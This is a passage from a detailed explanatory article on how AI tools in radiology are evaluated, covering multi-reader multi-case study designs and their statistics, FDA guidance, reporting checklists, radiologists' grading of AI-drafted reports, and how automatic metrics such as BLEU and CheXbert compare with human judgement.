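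In one split design, separate groups of radiologists read the same cases, one group with AI and the other without. Nobody sees a case twice, so memory can't affect the result, but the groups may differ in skill. Hillis and Schartz compared this design with a fully crossed one, using data from an older MRI study to estimate how much readers and cases vary. For about the same chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05, the fully crossed study needed 8 readers and 134 cases, or 2,144 readings, while the study with separate groups needed 20 readers and 135 cases, or 2,700 readings.

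A study can also divide both readers and cases into blocks. For example, 20 radiologists and 400 cases could form four blocks, each with five radiologists who read the same 100 cases with and without AI. Each radiologist then does 200 readings instead of 800. This design needs more cases than a fully crossed study of equal power, and each additional case needs a reference standard. It therefore suits studies where radiologists' time is scarce and verified cases are plentiful.

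Two of the six US radiologists in Kiraly and colleagues' study became unavailable halfway through, and two others replaced them. The researchers made sure that the same person did both readings of any one case, so that each reader was still compared with themselves.

### One sitting or two

In a sequential study, the radiologist reads a case without AI and records her answer. She then sees the software's output and can revise her answer. Because the two answers are only moments apart, factors unrelated to the software, such as tiredness or a change in how cautious she feels, cause little difference between them. The design also matches how people use a product sold as a second reader.

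The FDA warns of two biases that would exaggerate the benefit of the software. The second look gives the radiologist extra time with the images, so she might have noticed a nodule she first missed even without the AI. She may also put less effort into the first reading, or hold back a doubtful finding, because she knows she will get the AI's help later. One remedy is to withhold the AI's output for a random selection of cases and tell her which ones only after she has committed to her first answer, so that she has a reason to take every first reading seriously.

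A sequential study is a poor test of software that displays its marks from the start. Marks can affect where a radiologist looks, and she may search the rest of the image less carefully once she has seen them. If she has already searched the image on her own, the study will miss that effect. Products for concurrent reading therefore usually need two separate sessions, with the cases crossing over between them:

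| | First session | Second session, after a washout |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the cases | Without AI | With AI |
| Other half | With AI | Without AI |

If the radiologists become faster or more accurate between sessions, the improvement affects both conditions equally and cancels out. The design also adds random variation, because the same person can judge the same image differently a month later.

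A radiologist who first sees a tumour with a box around it may remember the tumour when the scan returns without the box. Her unaided score then includes some help from the AI, and the software looks less useful than it is. To prevent this, studies leave a gap, called a washout, between the readings with and without AI. The FDA recommends at least four weeks and says that longer may be advisable, but cites no evidence for the figure. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a gap of at least a month as common. A month is probably long enough for a radiologist to forget hundreds of ordinary scans, but perhaps not a very unusual one.

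Some researchers have every reader do all of the unaided readings first and all of the aided readings later. Even with a washout, anything else that changes between the sessions gets mixed up with the effect of the AI. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) used this design in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* to test software on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that causes brittle bones. Seven radiologists marked fractures on 336 images, waited eight weeks, and marked them again with AI. Their accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%. The software may well have caused the improvement, but the radiologists had also gained experience with an unfamiliar disease, and the design can't separate the two explanations. Reversing the order for half of the images would have helped without adding reading time.

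### Choosing what to measure

To calculate an AUC for each reader, researchers ask her to rate her suspicion on a scale, often from 0 or 1 to 100, instead of only answering yes or no. For sensitivity and specificity, they need a clinical decision, such as whether to call the patient back. The FDA recommends asking for this decision directly instead of deriving it later from the ratings. For example, a radiologist could first decide whether to call the patient back and then give a rating consistent with that decision.

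The FDA suggests the AUC or a similar measure for the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. A difference is usually easier to detect with the AUC because it uses the full range of ratings, but a higher AUC may not change anyone's care. If AI raises a radiologist's suspicion of a cancer from 60 to 80, the AUC may improve even though she would have recalled the patient at 60. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reported a modest rise in AUC with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. In the US lung study, the AUC rose by 0.023. When measured from recall decisions, specificity rose while sensitivity hardly changed (67.3% and 67.5%), so the benefit was mainly fewer false alarms.

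The ordinary AUC and per-patient sensitivity don't depend on whether the reader found the disease in the right place. A radiologist who misses a tumour in the left lung but suspects a harmless scar in the right one still gets credit for a correct positive. Localisation-based measures require the reader to mark the suspected location. In free-response ROC (FROC) analysis, the reader can make any number of marks, and the curve plots the share of abnormalities found against the number of false marks per case. In the location-specific version (LROC), a positive answer counts as correct only if the location is right.

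Scoring each finding rather than each examination can reverse a study's conclusion. Pauling and colleagues counted a fracture as found if the radiologist's box overlapped sufficiently with the reference box. Average sensitivity per fracture fell from 79.9% without AI to 77.1% with it, but sensitivity per examination rose from 87.9% to 91.9%. A child in this study could have several fractures in one examination, and a radiologist who marked any of them, or even marked the wrong place, got full credit for the examination. Scoring by examination may be enough if the only question is whether the child needs treatment, but not if the surgeon needs to know about each fracture.

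Reading time is easy to record but harder to interpret. In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, Cotena, Ayobi and colleagues (2024) tested software for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Three radiologists read 95 CT scans without the software and, a month later, with it. The time per scan fell from 21 to 14 seconds, but practice could explain part of the gain because the reading with AI always came second. Several of the researchers, including Cotena and Ayobi, worked for the manufacturer.

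In their main result, the average wait before a radiologist confirmed a dissection fell from 15.8 minutes to 5.1. Most of this reduction follows from the design, because the researchers assumed that all of the scans arrived at once, and the software moved the 33 dissections it had detected to the front of the queue. The average position of a dissection is 48th in a random queue of 95 scans and 17th when those 33 are at the front. At 21 seconds per scan, the new order alone would reduce the wait from about 17 minutes to 6. The reduction would be much smaller in a department where scans arrive one at a time and the queue is short.

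### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

The 18 radiologists in the tomosynthesis study produced 4,320 readings in each condition, but these are not 4,320 independent pieces of evidence. If the set happens to contain several cancers that the program marks particularly well, all 18 radiologists will benefit from the same luck. A method that Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995, and Hillis later improved, takes this into account. It starts with a separate accuracy score, such as an AUC, for each reader in each condition, and treats the score as a sum:

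accuracy of reader j in condition i = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | Overall mean accuracy |
| τᵢ | Effect of condition i (with or without AI), the same for all readers |
| Rⱼ | How much better or worse than average reader j is in general |
| (τR)ᵢⱼ | Interaction: how far the effect of the condition on reader j differs from its average effect |
| εᵢⱼ | Error, from the particular choice of cases and the reader's own inconsistency |

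The errors are correlated because the readers share cases, whereas in an ordinary analysis of variance they would be independent. Hillis and Schartz define three covariances, which measure how much two errors vary together. Cov1 is for the same reader in different conditions, Cov2 for different readers in the same condition, and Cov3 for different readers in different conditions.

If the set happens to contain unusually many easy cancers, all readers score well both with and without AI. This raises Cov2 and Cov3 equally, and the chance effect disappears when the researchers subtract one condition from the other. If the cancers are easy only with the AI's marks, all readers do well with AI but not without it, which raises Cov2 more than Cov3. This chance effect stays in the difference between the conditions, and adding more readers won't average it out.

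With two conditions and r readers, the variance of the difference in mean accuracy is:

Var(difference) = (2/r) × [MS(TR) + max(r(Cov2 − Cov3), 0)]

MS(TR) is the mean square for the interaction between condition (or "treatment") and reader. With two conditions, it is half the variance of the readers' gains. If AI adds exactly 0.03 to every reader's AUC, MS(TR) is zero, and it grows as the readers' gains become more varied. The "max" replaces Cov2 − Cov3 with zero when it is negative, which can happen by chance in small samples. Software can estimate the covariances by leaving out one case at a time and measuring how all the readers' scores change.

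Multiplying out the brackets in the formula gives the variance of the readers' gains divided by r, which is what an ordinary paired t-test uses, plus 2(Cov2 − Cov3). Adding readers shrinks only the first term.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten radiologists read a set of cases with and without AI, and their mean AUC is 0.03 higher with AI. MS(TR) is 0.0004 and Cov2 − Cov3 is 0.00008.

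The square bracket is 0.0004 + 10 × 0.00008 = 0.0012. Multiplying by 2/10 gives a variance of 0.00024. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.0155. The test statistic t is the gain divided by the standard error, or 0.03/0.0155 = 1.94. This is just below the 1.99 it would have to exceed to be significant at the 5% level.

The researchers could have recruited more readers or collected more cases. The table assumes the same gain of 0.03 each time.

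| Design | MS(TR) | Cov2 − Cov3 | Standard error | t | t needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 readers | 0.0004 | 0.00008 | 0.0155 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 20 readers | 0.0004 | 0.00008 | 0.0141 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| 10 readers, twice the cases | 0.0003 | 0.00004 | 0.0118 | 2.54 | 2.01 |
| 20 readers, twice the cases | 0.0003 | 0.00004 | 0.0105 | 2.86 | 1.97 |

The 20-reader study and the study with twice the cases involve the same number of readings, but the extra cases help more. Doubling the readers doesn't reduce the chance error they share from reading the same cases, so even with an unlimited number of readers, t could not exceed 2.37 on the original set. Doubling the cases halves Cov2 − Cov3 and lowers MS(TR) by making each reader's score more precise.

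MS(TR) falls only from 0.0004 to 0.0003 because half of the original value comes from real differences between radiologists, which more cases cannot remove. With a real component of 0.0002, 95% of radiologists would have a true gain between about −0.01 and 0.07, so some would do slightly worse with the AI even though it helps on average.

An ordinary paired t-test on the ten gains would leave out the covariance term and give t = 3.35, which looks like strong evidence. Hillis and Schartz consider such a test legitimate if the conclusion covers only the cases in the study. It does not show that the AI would help with future patients.

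The threshold for t depends on the degrees of freedom, for which Hillis introduced an improved formula. For two conditions, it is (r − 1) × [bracket/MS(TR)]², which gives 9 × 3² = 81 for the first row. The original formula, r − 1, gave 9 and a threshold of 2.26. The online chapter *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* describes a simulation of 2,000 studies in which the two conditions did not differ. A sound test at the 5% level should give about 100 false positives, but the original method gave none. A test this strict also misses real differences. With Hillis's formula, the false positive rate was 5%.

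The invented values are fairly realistic. The 18 individual gains in the tomosynthesis study give an MS(TR) of just under 0.0004. If only the readers varied, the standard error of the gain would be about 0.006. The published confidence interval for the gain (0.011 to 0.049) implies a standard error of about 0.01, and most of the difference presumably comes from the choice of cases.

### More readers or more cases?

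More cases are not always the better investment. Hillis and Schartz took their estimates of variation from a study in which five radiologists looked for aortic dissection on two kinds of MRI in 114 patients. The mean AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897, and the difference just missed significance (p = 0.0517). They then calculated what a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05:

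| Readers | Cases needed | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | More than 12,000 |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

With three readers, even 2,000 cases are too few, because researchers cannot separate the effect of the imaging method from the peculiarities of three people. Between five and eight readers, the total amount of reading required barely changes, so the choice depends on whether radiologists or verified cases are harder to find. Researchers with only a few readers should recruit more, but once they have about ten, additional cases will often help more.

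The number of diseased cases matters as well as the total. Kiraly and colleagues found the same AUC gain, 0.023, in two lung screening studies, each with six readers and about 300 patients. The gain was significant in the US study, which included 124 patients with cancer (p = 0.02), but not in the Japanese study, which had only 17 (p = 0.18), so each of them had a large influence on the AUC. The comparison is imperfect because the Japanese radiologists started from a much higher AUC (0.93 against 0.70). Still, a reader who looked only at the p-values could easily conclude that the software failed to help in the Japanese study, and the result is weak evidence for that.

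Reporting a confidence interval makes this kind of mistake less likely. For the first design in the worked example, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.001 to 0.061, so the AI might do nothing, or it might help twice as much as the study suggested. Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting the interval for this reason, and point out that calculating a study's power after it has finished adds no information beyond the interval.

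### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's 2022 guidance is not binding, and companies can propose other methods. It covers software that marks possible abnormalities, including the detection part of products that also offer a diagnosis, but not software that only moves urgent scans up the worklist. A separate regulation does require evidence that some products, including those that look for breast cancer on mammograms or nodules on chest X-rays, improve readers' performance. That evidence must use measures of diagnostic accuracy, so faster reading would not be enough.

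The FDA recommends a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis whether or not the study is fully crossed. It wants companies to set the hypotheses, endpoints, criteria for success and scoring rules before the study starts, including how closely a reader's mark must match the reference location. It also wants them to justify the numbers of readers and cases. Confidence intervals should reflect variation among readers and cases and, where relevant, uncertainty in the reference standard. The FDA also asks for separate results by features such as lesion size and scanner type. These subgroups need to be large enough for statistical significance only if the company wants to make a claim about them.

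Much of the guidance is about reusing test cases. Developers who see the results can tune their software to the test set, even unintentionally, which raises its score without benefiting patients. The FDA would prefer new cases whenever a company has retrained its software. If a company reuses cases, it should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often each one appears, log every use, and recruit new readers. Staff outside the testing team should see only summary results. The company should also report results separately for old and new cases, because a much better score on the old ones would suggest that the software had been tuned to them.

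### Reporting checklists

The FDA's recommendations are for companies seeking clearance. Researchers who publish in journals have reporting checklists, which cover more kinds of study but deal mainly with what to disclose. CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, applies to most papers on imaging AI. It covers where the images came from, how the researchers divided them between training and testing, who set the reference standard and how the model works. STARD-AI adapts STARD, a general checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, to tests that use AI, adding items about the data and about whether accuracy differs between groups of patients. DECIDE-AI is for the first small trials in which clinicians use a system with real patients. It covers things a laboratory study can miss, such as how the software fits into the working day, how users learn to work with it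 and what happens when it goes wrong.

CLAIM and STARD-AI are the more relevant checklists for an MRMC study, and DECIDE-AI becomes useful once the software is in use in a clinic. A paper can satisfy a checklist and still have a weak design. Pauling and colleagues report following CLAIM, and they describe their reading order clearly enough for readers to see that practice might explain part of their result.

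Hillis and Schartz complain that many published studies do not say whether their conclusions apply to other readers, other cases or both. They also note that researchers rarely publish the variances and covariances from their analyses. Without these figures, a team planning a new study has to guess how many readers and cases it needs, or pay for a pilot study to find out.

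## How do radiologists grade reports written by AI?

Detection software gives a number that researchers can compare with a reference standard. A drafted report may contain twenty statements, with one wrong and two vague, and also omit something important, so somebody has to decide how much each fault matters. Researchers usually ask radiologists to grade the text, and the grading method affects what the researchers can conclude.

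### Five ways to grade one draft

The draft for the young man with chest pain read, "Small left apical pneumothorax. Heart size normal," but the pneumothorax was on the right. The table shows how this mistake could be graded under five methods.

| Method | Result for this draft | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Error log | One significant error, wrong side | Whether the draft would save any work |
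| Rating from 1 to 5 | Perhaps a 2 | What was wrong |
| Ranking of four drafts | Second, behind a correct draft and ahead of two that miss the pneumothorax | Whether any of the four is good enough |
| Accept or reject | Reject | How close the draft came to acceptable |
| Edit count | One word changed | How much that word mattered |

An error log gives the most information but takes the most work. A rating is quicker, but graders use the scale differently. One radiologist may give a 1 to any report that names the wrong side of the body, while another gives the same report a 3 because the rest is fine. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each person rate two drafts of the same case, since a strict grader will be strict with both. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) needed human grades to test their automatic grading program, and in *RadMatch* they describe a collection called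 RadPref that works this way. Three chest and heart specialists rated two drafts for each of 100 reference reports on a scale from 1 to 5, and also logged the errors.

Counting edits comes closest to hospital practice, where a radiologist corrects a draft and signs it. However, some edits only reflect personal style, and errors that the radiologist overlooks are not counted, so a careless editor makes the model look better. The count also needs to be compared with the number of edits a standard normal report would need, because radiologists often start from that template and a draft saves editing only if it needs fewer changes.

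### Grading against the image or against another report

A radiologist can check an AI's draft against the scan itself or against the report a colleague wrote at the time. Comparing two reports is much faster, and all the graders work from the same facts. But a grader who sees only the text will mark a correct finding as made up if the original report left it out, a problem that also affects labels taken from reports.

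This happens easily when a model describes more of the body than the original radiologist did. Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ClinFusion* from their own model, which drafts reports on X-rays and CT scans. When they withheld the reason for the scan, the model's findings included an enlarged spleen and bone abnormalities. The reference report did not mention these areas, so nobody could tell from the text whether the findings were real.

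In principle, a grader who opens the scan can settle such questions. But she may miss findings herself, and disagreement among radiologists affects not only reference standards but also grades based on images.

### ReXVal and the counting of errors

ReXVal is a widely used set of graded chest X-ray reports, published in 2023. It pairs each of 50 hospital reports with four candidate reports. Six radiologists compared the 200 candidates with the originals and counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately. The errors fall into six types: a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the original does not make, and a failure to mention a change since an earlier scan.

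The candidates in ReXVal are existing reports retrieved from a large public collection, not written by AI, so they read naturally and are wrong mainly because they describe another patient's chest. ReXVal is therefore useful for testing automatic scores, but it can't show how good any report-writing model is. RadEvalExpert, a later set, has 624 drafts that three models wrote for 208 reference reports, and it includes an extra category for inarticulate wording.

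The ReXVal radiologists agreed well about which candidate reports had more errors. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two people rank the same items, was 0.81. If there are no ties, this means that two radiologists put about 90% of pairs of reports in the same order.

### MetricEval-BodyCT and what counts as significant

CT reports are longer than X-ray reports and contain more measurements. Corbière and colleagues built MetricEval-BodyCT, a set of graded CT reports, from the original reports of 100 CT scans, 50 of the chest and 50 of the abdomen and pelvis. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each report three times and planted up to seven errors in each version. The three versions of each report had the same style and a similar length, so that graders would respond to the content.

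Every planted error was supposed to be clinically significant. Of the 300 candidate reports, 16 had no planted errors and the other 284 had 1,072 in total. Four board-certified radiologists graded the reports, two for each report, without knowing what had been planted. For each error, they recorded the type, the line of the report, and whether it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up.

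The radiologists logged 1,582 errors in 600 readings, counting an error twice if both readers found it. The candidates contained 1,072 planted errors, so two readers could have logged 2,144 in total. They recorded roughly three-quarters of that number, even with the original report in front of them. They may have overlooked the rest, decided that some changes were not errors, or merged two errors into one. False alarms were rare. In 32 readings of the 16 clean candidates, the radiologists logged three errors and called none of them significant.

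The radiologists rated only 29% of the logged errors as significant. Most of the errors (57%) were invented findings, and they considered 71% of those insignificant, because an added finding is often benign. For instance, a false report of a small kidney cyst might not lead anyone to act. Errors of certainty, such as turning a possible diagnosis into a definite one, made up another 14%.

The radiologists judged 83% of invented findings insignificant in candidate reports with one or two planted errors, but only 65% in those with five to seven. The language model may have added more serious findings when it had to add many, or the radiologists may have graded more harshly once they had found several mistakes in the same report. The design can't separate these explanations, but the second would mean that the grade for one error depends on the other errors in the report.

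Radiologists also disagreed more about significance than about the errors themselves:

| What two radiologists compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Total number of errors | 0.69 |
| Number of invented findings | 0.82 |
| Number of missed findings | 0.66 |
| Number of significant errors | 0.40 |
| Ranking of the three versions by fidelity to the original | 0.65 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.40 would mean that the two radiologists put 30% of pairs in opposite orders. The tau may be low partly because there was less than one significant error per reading, which leaves little to rank. The gap between all errors and significant errors was smaller in RadPref, with taus of 0.89 and 0.77. The number of significant errors usually matters most for patients, but it depends heavily on who grades the reports. A study that relies on one radiologist to judge significance could reach a different result with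 another.

### Why an acceptance rate needs human reports

Radiologists reject some of their colleagues' reports, so an evaluation has to measure how often they accept those reports as well as the model's drafts. A 75% acceptance rate for the drafts would sound quite good if radiologists accepted only 78% of their colleagues' reports, but poor if they accepted nearly all of them.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MRI2Rep*, had radiologists grade reports as part of a test of a model that drafts liver MRI reports. One junior and one senior radiologist each graded 100 reports against the images on a three-point scale, and the best two scores counted as acceptance. The model had written 40 of the reports and hospital radiologists had written the other 60. The graders didn't know which reports the model had written, or how many.

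| | AI drafts accepted | Original reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 30 of 40 (75%) | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Second radiologist | 28 of 40 (70%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |

The grades given to the human reports show that the radiologists were not unusually strict, so most of the rejections reflect the quality of the AI drafts. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in rejection rates between the AI drafts and the human reports runs from about 6 to 36 percentage points for the first radiologist and from 17 to 45 for the second. The AI drafts were clearly worse, but 40 drafts are too few to tell whether they were slightly or much worse.

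Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.97 between the two radiologists, which is incompatible with the radiologists' acceptance rates. Those rates imply that they disagreed on at least two of the drafts and three of the originals. With five disagreements in 100 verdicts, kappa for accepting or rejecting a report cannot exceed 0.77. On the full three-point scale, it would still be below 0.95, because kappa is never higher than the raw agreement. Their agreement may well have been good, but it was not almost perfect.

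Graders can also accept drafts that contain many errors. In patients with liver lesions, the model scored only 29% on a measure that combines how many lesions it found with how many of its reported lesions were real. A lesion counted only if the model gave the right type and location. This score is not directly comparable with the acceptance rates, because it leaves out patients without lesions and relies on labels extracted from the original reports, which may be incomplete. But the graders probably also accepted drafts with faults they considered tolerable. The model builds its reports from 24 symbols, none of which can express the size of a lesion. An error log with a category for missing measurements would have recorded this omission every time.

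### Ranking several anonymous reports

People often find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to score either one. Yuan and colleagues asked six board-certified radiologists to rank four anonymous AI reports for each of 300 cases while viewing the original images. The cases were 100 chest X-rays, 100 chest CT scans and 100 abdominal CT scans. ClinFusion wrote two of the reports, one with access to additional software tools and one without. Gemini-3-Flash, a general model from Google, and Hulu-Med, a medical model, wrote the other two.

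The radiologists ranked the reports separately for factual accuracy (few invented findings), completeness (few missed abnormalities) and clinical usefulness. The researchers converted the ranks into points and added them up. ClinFusion with tools came first on every measure, significantly ahead of both competitors. The version without tools also beat both competitors.

The six radiologists agreed reasonably well on average. Their mean Kendall's W was 0.665, where 1 means identical rankings and random rankings would average about 0.17. But the standard deviation across cases was 0.275, so the radiologists were close to unanimous on some cases and hardly agreed on others. One would expect this if some sets contained an obviously bad report and others contained four reports of similar quality.

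With 300 cases and six graders, this is good evidence that the radiologists preferred ClinFusion's reports to those of the other two models. It is not evidence that the reports were good enough to use, because all four came from AI and one had to rank first. When Yuan and colleagues automatically compared ClinFusion's findings with reference reports, it scored below 28 out of 100 on two collections of CT scans, even with tools. Adding the hospital's own report as a fifth entry would have shown how far the top-ranked reports were from ordinary practice. The graders would have had more to read, but the study would not have needed more cases.

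### What 10 or 20 cases can show

Many papers that present a model include a much smaller expert check. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) had one radiologist grade written explanations for 20 randomly selected cases. In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists try a CT reporting model on 10 cases.

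Suppose a radiologist grades 20 drafts and finds no serious errors. If 17% of the model's drafts had a serious error, the chance of drawing 20 clean ones would be 0.83²⁰, or about 2.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the serious-error rate therefore runs from 0 to about 17%, so the study can't rule out a serious error in one draft out of six. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

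| Drafts graded | 95% interval if none has a serious error | 95% interval if 10% have one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% to 31% | 0% to 45% |
| 20 | 0% to 17% | 1% to 32% |
| 100 | 0% to 4% | 5% to 18% |
| 300 | 0% to 1% | 7% to 14% |

These intervals account only for chance in which cases were selected, and are calculated as if the grader were always right. With one grader, there is no way to estimate how much the result depends on that person. A second grader helps, but having two radiologists grade the same 10 cases doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using only 10 cases.

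The NV-Reason-CT check has other problems that a larger sample wouldn't solve. The radiologists first interpreted each scan alone and then, after a short distraction, looked at it again with the model's reasoning and draft report. They rated their agreement with ten statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.75 for "The reasoning trace includes correct statements about key observations" and 5.00 for the statement that the AI reduced the time needed to write the report. The average time they reported fell from about 26 minutes to 13.

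Radiologists are likely to work somewhat faster on a scan they have just read, with or without AI. Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge this and call the study preliminary. The radiologists also agreed almost unanimously that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions (4.95), but people who have been misled usually don't know it. Testing for this bias requires a reference standard and a comparison of diagnoses before and after using the AI.

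Small checks can still reveal faults. If a radiologist sees the same invented finding in five of ten drafts, the developers have a specific problem they can fix. But ten good drafts are too few to show that the model is safe. Samples are often this small in large part because the work is slow. At 26 minutes per scan, one radiologist would need about 130 hours to read 300 CT scans and write the reports.

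### Blinding and independence

A grader who knows that a report came from AI may look harder for mistakes, or may be more forgiving if she helped to build the model. Researchers usually guard against this by removing the names and shuffling the reports. Li and colleagues also varied the wording of their model's sentences so that repeated phrases would not identify its reports. They say that the radiologists reported no systematic way of recognising the AI drafts. A stronger check would be to ask the graders to guess the origin of each report and see whether they do better than chance. They may still recognise a hospital report by its content, because it may mention an earlier scan or another organ that the model never describes.

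A radiologist who has ranked a hundred sets of four reports may start to recognise each model's habits. This matters most if the graders are also co-authors of the paper, since they may know their own model's style and have a reason to want it to win. Three of the radiologists who graded MetricEval-BodyCT are listed in the acknowledgements instead of the author list. Myronenko and colleagues describe their two readers only as US board-certified radiologists with more than ten years of practice, so it is unclear whether these readers helped develop the model.

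A second grader also adds less if the two don't work separately. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two physicians review drafts by a new model and an older one for 22 chest X-ray examinations. The physicians wrote free-text notes on what each draft got right, got wrong and missed. For both models, the two physicians' notes on missed findings were identical in 21 of the 22 cases, apart from formatting. People who write independently seldom choose the same words that often, so the second set of notes may add little. Fan and colleagues treat the review as exploratory and could not confirm which files the physicians had seen. Before anyone makes clinical claims, they want a study with anonymous reports in random order, at least two blinded radiologists, and rules set in advance for settling disagreements.

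### Fluent text that hides errors

Language models learn from hospital reports, so their mistakes tend to sound like hospital reports. A common mistake is a comparison with a scan the model has never seen, such as "Heart size is unchanged", which a grader who reads quickly may let pass. In the review by Fan and colleagues, 20 of the older model's 22 drafts contained an unsupported comparison. The number fell to nine with the new model, but 20 of its 22 drafts still included at least one incorrect or unsupported statement. An overall rating could easily have hidden both the drop in unsupported comparisons and how little it changed the number of drafts with errors.

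A detailed grading form doesn't prevent this if it measures the wrong thing. The radiologist in the study by Harmanani and colleagues graded explanations of whether a breast lesion was cancer. The form had three parts: whether the model interpreted each feature correctly, whether it combined the features coherently, and whether its final risk category followed the guideline, given those features. Two existing models, Qwen2.5-VL and MedGemma, scored between 90% and 100% on every part but detected only 30% to 45% of the cancers in the larger test sets.

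Harmanani and colleagues' own model detected about 80% of the cancers, yet received lower marks than weaker models on most parts of the form. They suggest that the weaker models described whichever features made the simplest story, whether or not those features were in the image. A model that wrongly describes a cancer as smooth and oval can then apply the guideline correctly and conclude that it is benign. The form gave marks for that consistency but did not first have radiologists check whether the lesion in the image was smooth and oval, which would have caught the mistake.

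## Do automatic scores agree with radiologists?

Grading by hand is too slow for comparing many versions of a model on thousands of scans, so developers usually rely on automatic metrics. These programs compare each draft with the reference report, which a radiologist wrote for the same scan. A metric is useful only if it gives better scores to the drafts that radiologists would consider better.

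### How the metrics work

BLEU and ROUGE come from research on translation and summarisation, and both count shared words. BLEU is based on the share of the draft's words and short phrases that also appear in the reference. ROUGE gives more weight to how much of the reference appears in the draft. One common version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that both reports contain in the same order.

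BERTScore compares two reports by the meaning of their words. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. The software then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other report and averages the similarities. "Cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" can therefore match even though they share no words.

CheXbert is a program that reads a chest X-ray report and decides which of 14 labels apply, 13 for common findings and one for a normal film. CheXbert F1 is twice the number of labels shared by the two reports being compared, divided by the number of labels in one report plus the number in the other. Many researchers count only five of the labels, which do not include pneumothorax.

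RadGraph extracts more detail. It marks body parts and observations, records whether each observation is present, absent or uncertain, and links related words, such as "small" and "pneumothorax". The original RadGraph F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the body parts and observations and one for the links.

RadCliQ combines several of these scores in a formula that predicts how many errors radiologists would count. Its developers fitted the formula to the radiologists' grades in ReXVal, so a good result on ReXVal is not independent evidence that it works.

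### Three drafts scored by hand

Suppose the reference report is "Small right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal." The table scores three invented drafts against it. The RadGraph column covers only the words, not the links, and was counted by hand, so the software's result might differ slightly.

| Draft | Fault | BLEU | ROUGE-L | CheXbert F1 (14 labels) | RadGraph F1 (words only) |
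|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal." | Misses the pneumothorax | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 |
| "Small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal." | Wrong side | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| "Small pneumothorax on the right. Heart not enlarged. No pleural effusion." | None | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.80 |

The BLEU scores here are based on how many single words and pairs of neighbouring words match the reference. In the first draft, 9 of the 10 words match (the second "no" doesn't, because the reference has only one), as do 8 of the 9 pairs. The score is the square root of 0.9 × 0.889, or 0.89. In the third draft, 7 of 11 words and 2 of 10 pairs match, which gives 0.36. The highest BLEU score goes to the draft that could send a patient home with a collapsed lung, and the lowest to the only correct draft.

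CheXbert F1 gives the draft that misses the pneumothorax a lower score than the harmless rewording, but it doesn't measure whether a finding is on the correct side, so the second draft gets a perfect score. The five-label version would score all three drafts the same, because none of the five conditions is present in any of them. The RadGraph count is the same for the correct draft and the one that misses the pneumothorax.

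### Rank correlation

Three invented drafts can show that a metric can fail, but not how often. To find out, researchers ask radiologists to grade many drafts, then calculate a rank correlation between the grades and the metric's scores. Two common measures are Kendall's tau, which also measured agreement among the ReXVal radiologists, and Spearman's rho. Both run from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order).

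Suppose a radiologist ranks five drafts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a metric ranks the same drafts 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Kendall's tau compares the drafts in pairs. There are 10 pairs, of which 8 are in the same order in both rankings and 2 are not, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's rho uses the difference d between the two ranks of each draft. When there are no ties among n drafts:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

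The squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The same rankings give a tau of 0.6, so a tau from one study can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

Measured agreement also depends on which reports are compared. An X-ray with many abnormalities tends to produce longer reports with more mistakes. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) found a tau of 0.55 between the length of a report and its number of errors in ReXVal, so it compared only reports written about the same X-ray. Among pairs that received different scores, the report with fewer errors scored higher 45% of the time with BLEU and 50% with ROUGE-L, no better than chance. The figure for RadGraph F1 was 65%. This is a demanding test, because the candidate reports in ReXVal were chosen for already scoring highly on one metric or another.

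### The CLARITY study

In ReXVal, radiologists compared reports with other reports. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues had radiologists judge reports against the images in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (November 2026). The X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model from Google, wrote ten drafts for each X-ray, and two board-certified radiologists graded 970 drafts for 97 X-rays.

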